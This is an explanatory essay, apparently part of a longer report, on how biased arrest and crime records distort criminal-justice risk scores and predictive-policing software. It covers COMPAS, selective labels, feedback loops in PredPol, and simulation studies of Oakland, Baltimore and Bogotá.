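Testing a proxy takes less guesswork in health care, because researchers have both the proxy, medical spending, and a direct measure of need. The same authors trained two models to predict spending, using data that imitated real patient records. The model trained without past spending and demographic information found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many places the care programme had.

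### Fair on rearrest, unfair on reoffending

The best-known dispute over the fairness of risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated higher-risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates.

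Both findings can be true, because the groups had different base rates. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants in the Broward data for violent offences. A group with more high scores will have more members above any cut-off, including some whom police never rearrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that, to equalise the false positive rates, a court that detained everyone with a risk above 25% would have to change the cut-off to 17% for Black defendants and 31% for White defendants. They argue that this could leave both groups worse off.

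However, both sides were measuring errors against rearrest. Suppose a tool gives 100 people in each of two groups a risk score of 20%, and police later rearrest 20 in each group. The score is equally well calibrated to rearrest for both groups. But if police detect half of the first group's reoffending and a quarter of the second's, the same score corresponds to a reoffending rate of 40% in the first group and 80% in the second. The false positives are misleading too, because 20 of the 80 people whom police did not rearrest in the first group reoffended, compared with 60 of the 80 in the second.

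Corbett-Davies and Goel, who are critical of most fairness tests, call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest predicting arrests for violence, which they think are less biased than drug arrests. The evidence from 16 states partly supports them, because police did not generally arrest Black offenders more readily once they knew of a violent crime. But the main COMPAS recidivism scale counts any new misdemeanour or felony, so it includes the offences whose detection rates differ most.

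*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports an experiment with a common type of model trained on the COMPAS data, counting COMPAS scores of six to ten as high-risk. When the model was forced to flag Black defendants and everyone else at almost the same rate, its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 5% for the others. The paper argues that this accuracy is measured against a biased stand-in for reoffending, so losing some of it need not put the public at greater risk.

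They are right that it need not, but they also claim that if COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending, the adjusted model should be no less accurate about reoffending. This does not follow, because flagging two groups at equal rates corrects the bias exactly only if equal shares of each group are truly high-risk. Otherwise, it can overcorrect. They checked their models against a two-year follow-up, but that too recorded new arrests rather than offending, so they could not measure accuracy on offending.

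The paper also reports that the model widened the racial gap already present in the COMPAS scores, and attributes this to the biased outcome. But a cut-off can widen a gap even when the labels are perfectly accurate. If 45% of one group and 55% of another have some outcome, a model that uses only group membership and flags everyone whose chance is above 50% will flag nobody in the first group and everybody in the second.

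### Estimating the gap in four risk tools

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much differential enforcement affects risk tools already in use. They sampled 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records for 1992 to 2012 and calculated their scores using the published formulas of four tools. Average scores were close for Black and White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records.

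The researchers then estimated how many offences were missing from those records. For each type of crime and each demographic group, they used

offences = arrests / arrest rate

If police made 200 drug arrests in a group and 2% of drug offences led to an arrest, the group would have committed 10,000 drug offences, 9,800 of them without an arrest. The arrest rates came from two national surveys. For drug offences and drink-driving, people reported their own conduct and arrests. For theft, assault, robbery and sexual offences, victims described the offender and said whether an arrest followed. The researchers simulated who committed the offences without arrests by distributing them at random within each group, giving more to people with past arrests for the same type of crime. They then compared Black and White people again, this time matching them on arrests and simulated offences together.

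The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded White people's, as a percentage of each tool's full range:

| Tool | Similar arrest record | Similar total of arrests and simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
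| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The first tool's scores run from 1 to 6, so 7.1% of the range is about a third of a point. This average difference is modest, but it could move someone near a cut-off across it.

The direction of the result follows largely from the method. If the surveys imply that police arrest Black offenders more often, a Black and a White person with the same estimated offending will tend to have different numbers of arrests, and these tools count arrests. The study adds an estimate of the effect's size. This estimate was fairly stable when Zilka and colleagues changed how they distributed the missing offences, including the share they gave to people with an arrest record. But national arrest rates may not fit Harris County. The comparison between Hispanic and White people barely changed, possibly because the researchers had to use White arrest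 rates for Hispanic offenders, on whom the victim survey had too little data.

In this study the inputs are distorted because the tools add up past arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this feature bias and think it is easier to fix than label bias. If developers had accurate labels, they could let the model weigh past arrests differently for each group, and it might learn that a drug arrest predicts violence less well for Black defendants. This remedy is unreliable when the label is also arrest. The same heavy enforcement that lengthened a person's record also makes their next arrest more likely, so the model is less likely to learn to discount the record.

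### Outcomes that are missing because of a judge's decision

A separate difficulty is the selective-labels problem: analysts see outcomes only for some people, and somebody's earlier decision determines which ones. A judge who detains a defendant before trial makes it impossible to know whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if free. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes this as

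Y = D × Y*

where Y* is what the defendant would do if released, and D is 1 if the judge releases them and 0 if not. For a detained defendant, Y is 0 whatever Y* would have been.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 140 of those released. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 would have been rearrested if judges had released them too, so the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14% (none of the 300) to 44% (all of them). An analyst can at least see from the records which 300 outcomes are missing, but the records don't show which outcomes are wrong because of label bias. Some of the 560 released defendants without a new arrest also reoffended, and their records look the same as those of the defendants who didn't.

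Selective labels and inaccurate labels can occur separately. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a model that predicts whether a person whom police have stopped is carrying contraband. Officers learn the answer only when they search someone, so the labels are selective, but a thorough search gives an accurate label. A county that released every defendant would have no selective labels, but its rearrest data would still miss undetected crimes.

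When labels are selective, analysts can sometimes fill in the missing ones by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. That assumption fails if judges act on things the records omit, such as how a defendant behaves in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that analysts may then be able to calculate only a range for an algorithm's performance. Even with a perfect solution, analysts would learn only which detained defendants police would have rearrested, not which ones would have offended.

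### Comparison with judges

Defenders of risk scores point out that judges also make mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an imperfect algorithm can be better than leaving a decision to people with their own biases. The leading evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) compared an algorithm with judges deciding whom to detain before trial. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violence, while reducing racial disparities. They concluded that judges often treat irrelevant details as informative.

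To make the comparison despite selective labels, the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the 80 whom the strict judge released. Because the judges had similar cases, a lower rate of bad outcomes in the algorithm's 80 suggests that it chose better than the strict judge did.

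The results show what could happen if courts followed the algorithm, but judges may not follow it. Zilka and colleagues cite research in Virginia that found no change in crime or incarceration after judges adopted a risk tool, and no evidence of a change in racial disparities in sentencing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites a study of Kentucky, where missed court dates and pretrial crime rose after a law made risk assessment mandatory.

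The comparison also assumes that choosing whom to detain by their risk of arrest is a good way to prevent offences. In the two-district example, suppose a judge must detain 1,000 of the 2,000 residents and picks them at random. On average, 20 of the people who would have been arrested remain free, as do 100 offenders. An algorithm that detains everyone in District B leaves only ten people free who would have been arrested, but the same 100 offenders. By the usual measure, the algorithm halves crime compared with the judge's random selection, but it prevents no more offending.

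Real algorithms use more information than a person's district, and some of that information probably does predict offending. Judges rely on arrest records too, so they may share the same bias. An algorithm's advantage over judges, measured in arrests, is still reasonable evidence that it makes better decisions if detection rates are similar across defendants, or if the advantage is too large for differences in detection to explain. The evidence is stronger for missed court dates, because courts record which released defendants fail to appear.

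## How patrol forecasts change the data they are retrained on

A risk score carries whatever bias its training data had when developers built it. Patrol software has a further problem because it is regularly retrained on new records. In the Los Angeles trial, the program re-estimated its formula every morning from the past year of records, and officers following its maps could add to those records during the day. This can create a feedback loop, in which predictions change police activity and so change the records used for the next predictions. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report from the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), calls such a loop "runaway" if it keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

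The feedback loop works mainly through discovered incidents, which are offences recorded because police were there to see them. Reported incidents come from victims and witnesses, who can call the police regardless of where officers are patrolling. The strength of the loop depends largely on what share of the recorded incidents were discovered rather than reported.

### How the software scores one square

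PredPol's formula, from Mohler and colleagues, adds a square's background rate, μₙ, to a temporary boost from each crime recorded there. A crime *a* days ago adds θω e^(−ωa), where θ is the average number of follow-on crimes and ω sets how quickly the boost fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day, or one every 50 days, and had burglaries 1, 4 and 20 days ago. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, each burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, reduced according to its age:

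| Source | Reduction for age | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Background | none | 0.0200 |
| Burglary 1 day ago | × 0.905 | 0.0181 |
| Burglary 4 days ago | × 0.670 | 0.0134 |
| Burglary 20 days ago | × 0.135 | 0.0027 |
| Total | | 0.0542 |

The total is about one crime every 18 days. A square with a background rate of 0.05 and no recent crime would rank just below this one, although its background rate is two and a half times as high.

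The records do not show which crimes were follow-ons, so the program has to estimate this. It starts with a guess at the parameters and divides each past crime among its possible sources in proportion to the terms of the formula. If a fourth burglary happened in this square now, the program would attribute 37% of it to the background, 33% to yesterday's burglary and 30% to the two older ones. It then adds up the background portions over the year to get a new estimate of μₙ, and uses the other portions to get new estimates of θ and ω. The program repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

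Suppose a patrol visits the square and an officer finds and records one more burglary. Tomorrow's rate will be about 0.069 instead of 0.051, and the extra incident will stay in the data for a year. The formula counts it the same way as a burglary reported by a victim. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged that the model does not account for police interrupting a chain of crimes and suggested adding patrol times and locations to future versions.

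### Drug crime in Oakland

In the best-known test of this method on biased records, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on old police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and noted which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Oakland had not deployed the software this way, and The Markup pointed out that the study used no actual PredPol predictions.

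Lum and Isaac estimated where people used drugs in Oakland by combining a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

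The algorithm mostly flagged squares in areas that the police data already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at about one and a half times the White rate. By the survey-based estimate, all these groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

Lum and Isaac then added a simulated feedback loop to the study by increasing the crimes recorded in each flagged square by 20% and giving the algorithm the enlarged records on later days. The gap between its forecasts for flagged squares and for the rest of the city grew steadily wider than in the run without added crimes.

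Critics objected that some people use drugs away from home, that PredPol trains on crime reports instead of arrests, and that it does not forecast drug crime. Lum answered them in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. About 65% of the incidents in the Oakland data were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. The data also included reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had picked drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it, and they meant their argument to apply to any software trained on uncorrected police records.

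Her replies are good for drug crime, but they do less to show that the same would happen with burglary, where victims supply most of the records. The 20% was also an assumption. It is a fairly mild one, because adding a fixed 20% to the historical count can never raise a square's recorded crime above 1.2 times its original level. So the simulation shows a feedback loop that widens a gap only up to a limit.

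### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out when a feedback loop runs away. It models one officer who visits one of two districts each day, and represents the crime records as an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays the same.

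Suppose the urn starts with three balls for district A and two for district B. A few days might go like this:

| Day | District visited | Crime found? | A balls | B balls | Chance of visiting A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | B | Yes | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 4 | A | Yes | 5 | 3 | 63% |

If both districts have the same crime rate, the expected value of A's share of the balls stays at 60%. In any one run, the share settles over time at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. The distribution's shape here depends only on the starting balls. With three balls and two at the start, the share could settle almost anywhere, but with 60 and 40 it will usually settle between 50% and 70%.

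The crime rate has no effect on this result. If A's larger starting count came from years of heavier policing, the urn will on average preserve the imbalance however many crimes the officer finds. An officer who instead chose a district each day by coin toss would eventually collect equal numbers of records from both districts and learn that they are alike.

When the crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were sent in proportion to crime, B would get 52.4% of visits. But B would then produce 54.8% of the new records, because it has more visits and more crime per visit. If its share of visits rises to 54.8%, it produces 57.1% of the new records. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of visits, and Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn ends up sending the officer to B every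 day.

That proof is about the very long run. If A and B start with equal numbers of balls and we ignore chance, then by the time A's count has grown a thousandfold, B's will have grown about two-thousandfold, and B will still be getting only two-thirds of the visits. With a gap this small, a real police department might never come close to the final state. The shift is faster if the software discards old records, as PredPol does, because a large stock of old balls no longer slows it.

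Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the district with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with the second-highest, which had 379, and with a randomly chosen district that had 7. The survey-based estimates of daily drug use were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents. In proportion to those estimates, the top district should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. In both comparisons, the simulations converged within 1,000 days on sending every patrol to the top district.

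### Adding reports from the public

These results assume that the records contain only discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues next added reported incidents, which arrive from both districts whether or not the officer is there. In the long run, the share *x* of patrols that goes to A then satisfies

x = (w_r r_A + x w_d d_A) / (w_r (r_A + r_B) + w_d (x d_A + (1 − x) d_B))

Here *r* and *d* are the rates of reported and discovered incidents in each district, and w_r and w_d are their weights in the data. The weights add up to 1. The numerator is what district A adds to the records, and the denominator is what both districts add. Only the discovered incidents depend on *x*.

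Solving this equation for the two Oakland districts with the most incidents shows how much the mix matters. Like the original analysis, this calculation assumes that both kinds of incident occur in proportion to actual crime.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols to the top district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (the correct share) |
| 25% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
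| 99% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reported incidents weaken the feedback without removing it, though the error is only about three percentage points when reported incidents and those found by patrols are weighted equally. The feedback becomes severe when nearly all the data come from patrols, as might happen with drug possession.

The equation may understate the problem because it assumes that patrols don't affect what the public reports, whereas people can also flag down a passing officer. Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption brought their results closer to the correct rate. When they replaced the urn with PredPol's own algorithm and simulated it for a year, the algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

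Their correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. The more often police go to a district, the smaller the fraction of its discovered incidents that enters the training data. Here is how it works over 1,000 days if the officer spends 90% of them in A, again with crime rates of 10% and 11%:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days visited | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
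| Fraction kept | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes kept | 9 | 9.9 |

The raw records make area A look eight times as bad as area B. Thinning the incidents found on patrol, by dropping more of them where patrols were more frequent, leaves records in the correct ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. Reported incidents need no thinning because they did not depend on a patrol visit.

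With this filter, the urn converged to the correct shares in the Oakland simulations. PredPol's forecasts also moved to around them but remained noisy. The filter works on the software's input data, so a police department could use it without access to the vendor's code. But the department would have to record which incidents its officers discovered and how likely a patrol was to be in each place. It would also need some patrols everywhere, because no weighting can recover crimes from a district that police never visit. Ensign and colleagues warn that the fix may fail if recorded incidents do not track true crime, for instance because victims in some areas seldom call the police.

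### Hot spots from random crime

In the urn model, chance alone can send more patrols to one of two identical districts. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) found something similar when they ran PredPol's algorithm on simulated crimes spread uniformly at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. The simulated police recorded about 30% of crimes by default, and a larger share in squares with high forecasts.

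The feedback loop was visible by the tenth simulated day. By day 48, the squares had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, even though the true crime rate was still the same everywhere. A few squares had more crimes early on by chance, which raised their forecasts, and the extra recording kept those forecasts high.

Chapman and colleagues concluded that the choice of model can create a biased loop without biased data, but their further tests qualify this. When they removed the police-generated reports, the algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background. When they made patrols add only a little to the default recording rate, the two groups did not form. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that removing the police reports changed the data, not the model.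 The loop seems to need both a model that responds to recent records and patrols that add a lot to those records.

The amount of crime in the simulation was also very unrealistic. In one run, Chapman and colleagues placed 16,000 crimes a day on the grid, or ten per square. The Southwest Division in the Los Angeles trial covered about 1,500 of PredPol's squares and had roughly nine crimes a day of the types in the forecast. When Chapman and colleagues used sparser data modelled on police records from Kent in England, the forecasts reinforced themselves less but also had little relation to true crime. They considered that test inconclusive on feedback.

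### Baltimore: PredPol against ordinary hot-spot maps

None of these studies shows whether the software is worse than what police would do without it. Departments were already sending patrols to places with many recorded crimes, and the crimes those patrols record can also send more patrols to the same places. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of Baltimore.

The simulation covered 300 days from the start of 2019 and treated the city's real crime records as if they were a complete list of offences. PredPol's algorithm represented predictive policing. Two simpler programs represented hot-spot policing. They mapped where past crimes clustered, without giving extra weight to the latest ones. One used the past month of records and the other used at least a year.

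Each program assigned officers to neighbourhoods every day. The chance that police detected a crime was 1 − 0.5^k, where *k* is the number of officers in the neighbourhood, so one officer had a 50% chance and two had 75%. Only detected crimes, and in some scenarios reported ones, went into the next day's data. The researchers ran eight scenarios 20 times each, combining

- 40 or 400 officers;
- a 40% chance that the public reported a crime, or no reporting at all;
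- all crimes, or aggravated assaults only.

The study measured accuracy as the share of crimes that police detected. It measured racial fairness by the gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of officers, and by the gap in officers relative to crime. It also measured inequality among all neighbourhoods with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every neighbourhood gets the same and rises with inequality.

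Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol did best. It was the most accurate program in seven of the eight scenarios and had the most equal distribution among neighbourhoods in six. It had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. But its results also tended to deteriorate. This table gives the number of scenarios in which each kind of inequality grew over time:

| Type of inequality | PredPol | One-month hot-spot map | Long-history hot-spot map |
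|---|---|---|---|
| Among all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

By the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues think PredPol might be worse in the long run, since its bias mostly grew faster. They are extrapolating, because they stopped after 300 days. The trends may not have continued, because changes in real crime sometimes drew patrols to new areas and interrupted the loop.

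The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults, PredPol sent a growing share of officers to Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it shifted officers towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were White, including Canton and Mount Vernon. In this simulation, at least, feedback amplified whatever geographic concentration the records already contained.

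The comparison with hot-spot maps is the most useful part of the study, because all the programs faced the same simplified conditions. The levels of bias it reports are less reliable. One officer somewhere in a neighbourhood would not detect half of its burglaries and car thefts, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much crime police discover, and therefore the feedback. The simulation also treats police records as the true list of crimes, so it leaves out any bias already in them.

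### Do patrols add records or prevent crimes?

The share of recorded crime that patrols discover varies by offence and is hard to find. Lum and Isaac considered it unknown how much bias comes from policing and how much from public reporting. PredPol's developers consider their inputs among the safer ones. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler note that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, so any feedback loop would lead police towards places where people are calling for help. Although two of them co-founded PredPol, all three accept that there may be reason for pessimism if a system uses arrests or offences that police have wide discretion to pursue.

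All the simulations above also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crimes, police have fewer to record. Suppose a square has 100 offences a year, of which police record 50, and extra patrols prevent ten. If police still record 50% of offences, the records fall to 45 and the square's forecast goes down. If the patrols discover more offences and raise the recorded share to 60%, the records rise to 54, and the forecast goes up although crime has fallen. In this example, the loop reinforces itself only if patrols raise the recorded share above about 56%.

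Patrols can also skew the forecast in the opposite direction by deterring crime. The software may stop flagging a square because patrols were keeping crime down there, and crime may return after they leave. This would also create a feedback loop, but it would move patrols around instead of keeping them in the same squares.

The closest thing to a measurement in a real deployment is *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), which studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to its forecasts, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with squares of similar risk that no longer appeared on the maps.

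She found that being on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 squares. She also found weaker evidence that it increased recorded traffic incidents. She concluded that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the forecasts use. This department's forecasts used assaults, robberies, shots fired, vehicle thefts and burglaries, so the fall in serious crime would tend to lower a square's next forecast. The extra traffic incidents could not raise it, because the software did not use them. A department that included such offences might get the reinforcing loop that critics describe.

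The Los Angeles trial provides weaker evidence. In the Southwest Division, 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%) fell inside PredPol's squares on days when officers did not have its map, and 38 of 981 (3.9%) on days when they did. Chance could easily explain that difference, but there is no sign that patrols discovered additional burglaries and thefts in the squares. At average patrol levels, officers spent only about half an hour a day in each square.

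On average, 97% of the squares on the division's forecast map were there again the next day, and 62% were there a month later. A feedback loop would produce this persistence, but so would burglars who keep returning to the same streets, especially when the program uses a full year of data.

Jabri measured one step of the loop, from the map to the records. The studies that follow the whole loop through repeated retraining are simulations, including all those that found runaway behaviour. They usually assume that police obey the forecast, whereas FRA notes that people normally help decide where patrols go. Outside researchers have had little chance to check what happens in practice because, as The Markup reported, the companies did not publicly release their raw data. To measure a full loop, researchers would need several years of forecasts and patrol locations, and a record of whether an officer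 or a member of the public found each incident.

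## Whether other records or statistical corrections repair the data

Runaway feedback requires records that patrols generate themselves, such as drug arrests. PredPol's main reply to its critics was that it did not use such records. In its 2019 post, PredPol said its information was "collected directly from the victim of the crime itself". Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, repeated the point to The Markup for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), and added that the company told police departments to leave out offences that lack a clear victim and depend on officers' discretion, such as drug offences.

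The Markup found that four departments used the software to predict drug crimes anyway between 2018 and 2021. The police chief in one, Piscataway, New Jersey, did not recall any advice against it. *PredPol Inc*, an earlier marketing text, had advertised predictions of "drug incidents" and gang activity. Lum and Isaac, who ran the Oakland study, wrote in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that police in Kent, England, had used the software for nuisance crimes.

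PredPol's data also included more than victims' reports. Departments sent the company an automatic feed of crime reports, and police officials told The Markup that officers had filed some of these themselves. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, lists incidents discovered by police among the algorithm's inputs. But such incidents may be a small share of the data once drug crime is excluded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses made about 80% of reports and police at the scene about 6%. In the earlier calculation for two Oakland districts, giving discovered incidents a 6% weight would shift the long-run division of patrols by less than one percentage point.

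PredPol's reply therefore answers the worry about feedback well if departments follow its advice, but it does not address crimes that victims never report. MacDonald said people are likely to file a report if someone burgles their house or steals their car. The national victim survey supports him on car theft, since police learn of about three-quarters of cases, but they learn of only about two in five burglaries.

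Some groups also report crimes more often than others. According to federal figures that The Markup cites, White victims of violent crime are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. If those patterns hold within a city, software trained on victims' reports will send too many patrols to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

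### The argument that biased records lead to too little policing

PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham expected the opposite error in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018). He reasons that a prejudiced officer may play down a crime when meeting a victim, for instance by recording a burglary as vandalism, but may exaggerate it when catching a suspect. Police learn of most crimes from the public, so he thinks playing down is much more common. Prejudice would then make minority neighbourhoods look safer than they are, and the software would send them too few patrols.

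He tested how much this would affect PredPol's formula by simulating 620 crimes in one place and deleting between 2% and 20% of them at random. The estimated background rate fell roughly in proportion to the share deleted. For most deletion levels, though, the change was no larger than the chance variation between simulations with complete data. When he added crimes instead, the change began to exceed that variation once the additions passed about 5%.

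This offers limited reassurance because chance variation averages out over many days, while a bias that removes a tenth of the crimes from every square in a district consistently lowers their counts. Brantingham accepts that random deletion is unrealistic, and that even a small bias can affect whether a square near the cut-off is patrolled.

The software also ranks places against each other, so missing records distort the ranking when a larger share of crimes goes unrecorded in one neighbourhood than in another. Brantingham notes that White victims under-report more than Black and Latino victims, which pushes forecasts towards Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The prejudice he describes has the opposite effect, and he does not establish which effect is larger.

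### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated the effect of unequal crime reporting on its own. They used a chamber of commerce survey of about 10,000 people across all 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. The share of residents who had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

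The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes with a formula like PredPol's and set each district's total to match its population and victimisation rate. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district equalled its reporting rate. The simulation had no patrols, arrests or discovered incidents, so unequal reporting was the only bias in the data.

One model was trained on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model flagged the 50 one-kilometre squares it rated riskiest. The model trained on all the crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, 20.4% of the right number, and gave Kennedy 126.1%, or about three squares too many each day.

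This is because Kennedy had about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many who went to the police, based on the survey figures.

Akpinar and colleagues also calculated how much crime had to actually occur in a square before the model flagged it. The last column below gives the average minimum, in crimes per square per day. The numbers are low because they scaled down the city's population to save computing time.

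| District | Residents victimised in six months | Victims who reported | Crime needed for a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be flagged as a hot spot. With complete data, the minimum needed was about 0.5 in all the districts that regularly had hot spots. A much simpler program that averaged past crime counts made similar errors, so the problem was not specific to PredPol's method.

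The errors did not correspond to how wealthy a district was. Usaquén, which received too few hot spots, is one of the richest districts in Bogotá, although it also has poor neighbourhoods. Middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Kennedy both received too many.

These numbers come from a simulation of one city where few victims go to the police, so the size of the error will differ elsewhere. But the error requires only that reporting rates vary by area, and many simulations leave out that variation. In the Baltimore comparison of PredPol with hot-spot maps, Semsar and colleagues used the same 40% reporting rate for every neighbourhood, which they list as a limitation.

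### Correcting forecasts with a survey

A city that knows its reporting rates could divide each square's forecast by the rate for its district. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, most districts got closer to the right number of hot spots, but the model often picked the wrong squares within those districts.

Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have 20 crimes. At a 13% reporting rate, police should hear of two or three in each, but by chance they might hear of one in the first square and four in the second. Dividing the counts by 0.13 gives estimates of about 8 and 31 crimes. The correction makes up for the district's low reporting on average, but it also magnifies the chance difference between the squares.

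A separate reporting rate for each square would help, but surveys are far too small to supply one. The Bogotá grid had nearly 900 squares, so a survey of 10,000 people would reach about 11 people in each, of whom one or two would have been victims. Such surveys also usually record where people live, while patrol forecasts require the location of the crime.

Reporting rates can change, too. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crimes after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. With a correction based on an older survey, the drop in reports would have looked like a drop in crime.

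### Other possible labels

Developers could train on other records, but each has its own gaps.

| Label | What it adds | What it still misses | Detail available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' reports | Crimes that police did not have to find | Crimes that nobody reports or that officers decline to record | Place and time |
| Emergency calls | Requests for help before an officer decides what to record | Crimes that nobody calls about; some calls involve no crime | Place and time |
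| Arrests for violence | A named suspect, with less police discretion than for drugs | Unreported and unsolved crimes | Person, place and time |
| Convictions | A guilty plea or proof in court | Everything missing from arrests, plus cases that prosecutors drop | Person, often long after the offence |
| Surveys of offending | Offences unknown to police | Offences that people conceal | Demographic groups; larger areas through modelling |
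| Surveys of victims | Crimes that nobody reported | Murder and crimes without an individual victim | Usually a nation or broad type of area |

Records detailed enough to direct a patrol or score a person leave out offences that the authorities never learned about. Surveys include some of those offences but provide little information about a particular street, and they cannot supply a label for a named defendant, who would have good reason to lie. Butcher and colleagues estimated each county's marijuana use by applying national rates for each demographic group to the local population. That works for comparing enforcement across counties, but it cannot show which streets have more drug use than expected from their demographics.

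Emergency calls are probably the most useful addition for patrol forecasts, because a call stays on record even if an officer declines to write a report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* cites research in Kensington which found that police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from White working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Call records could restore the rejected complaints but would still miss incidents that people never reported.

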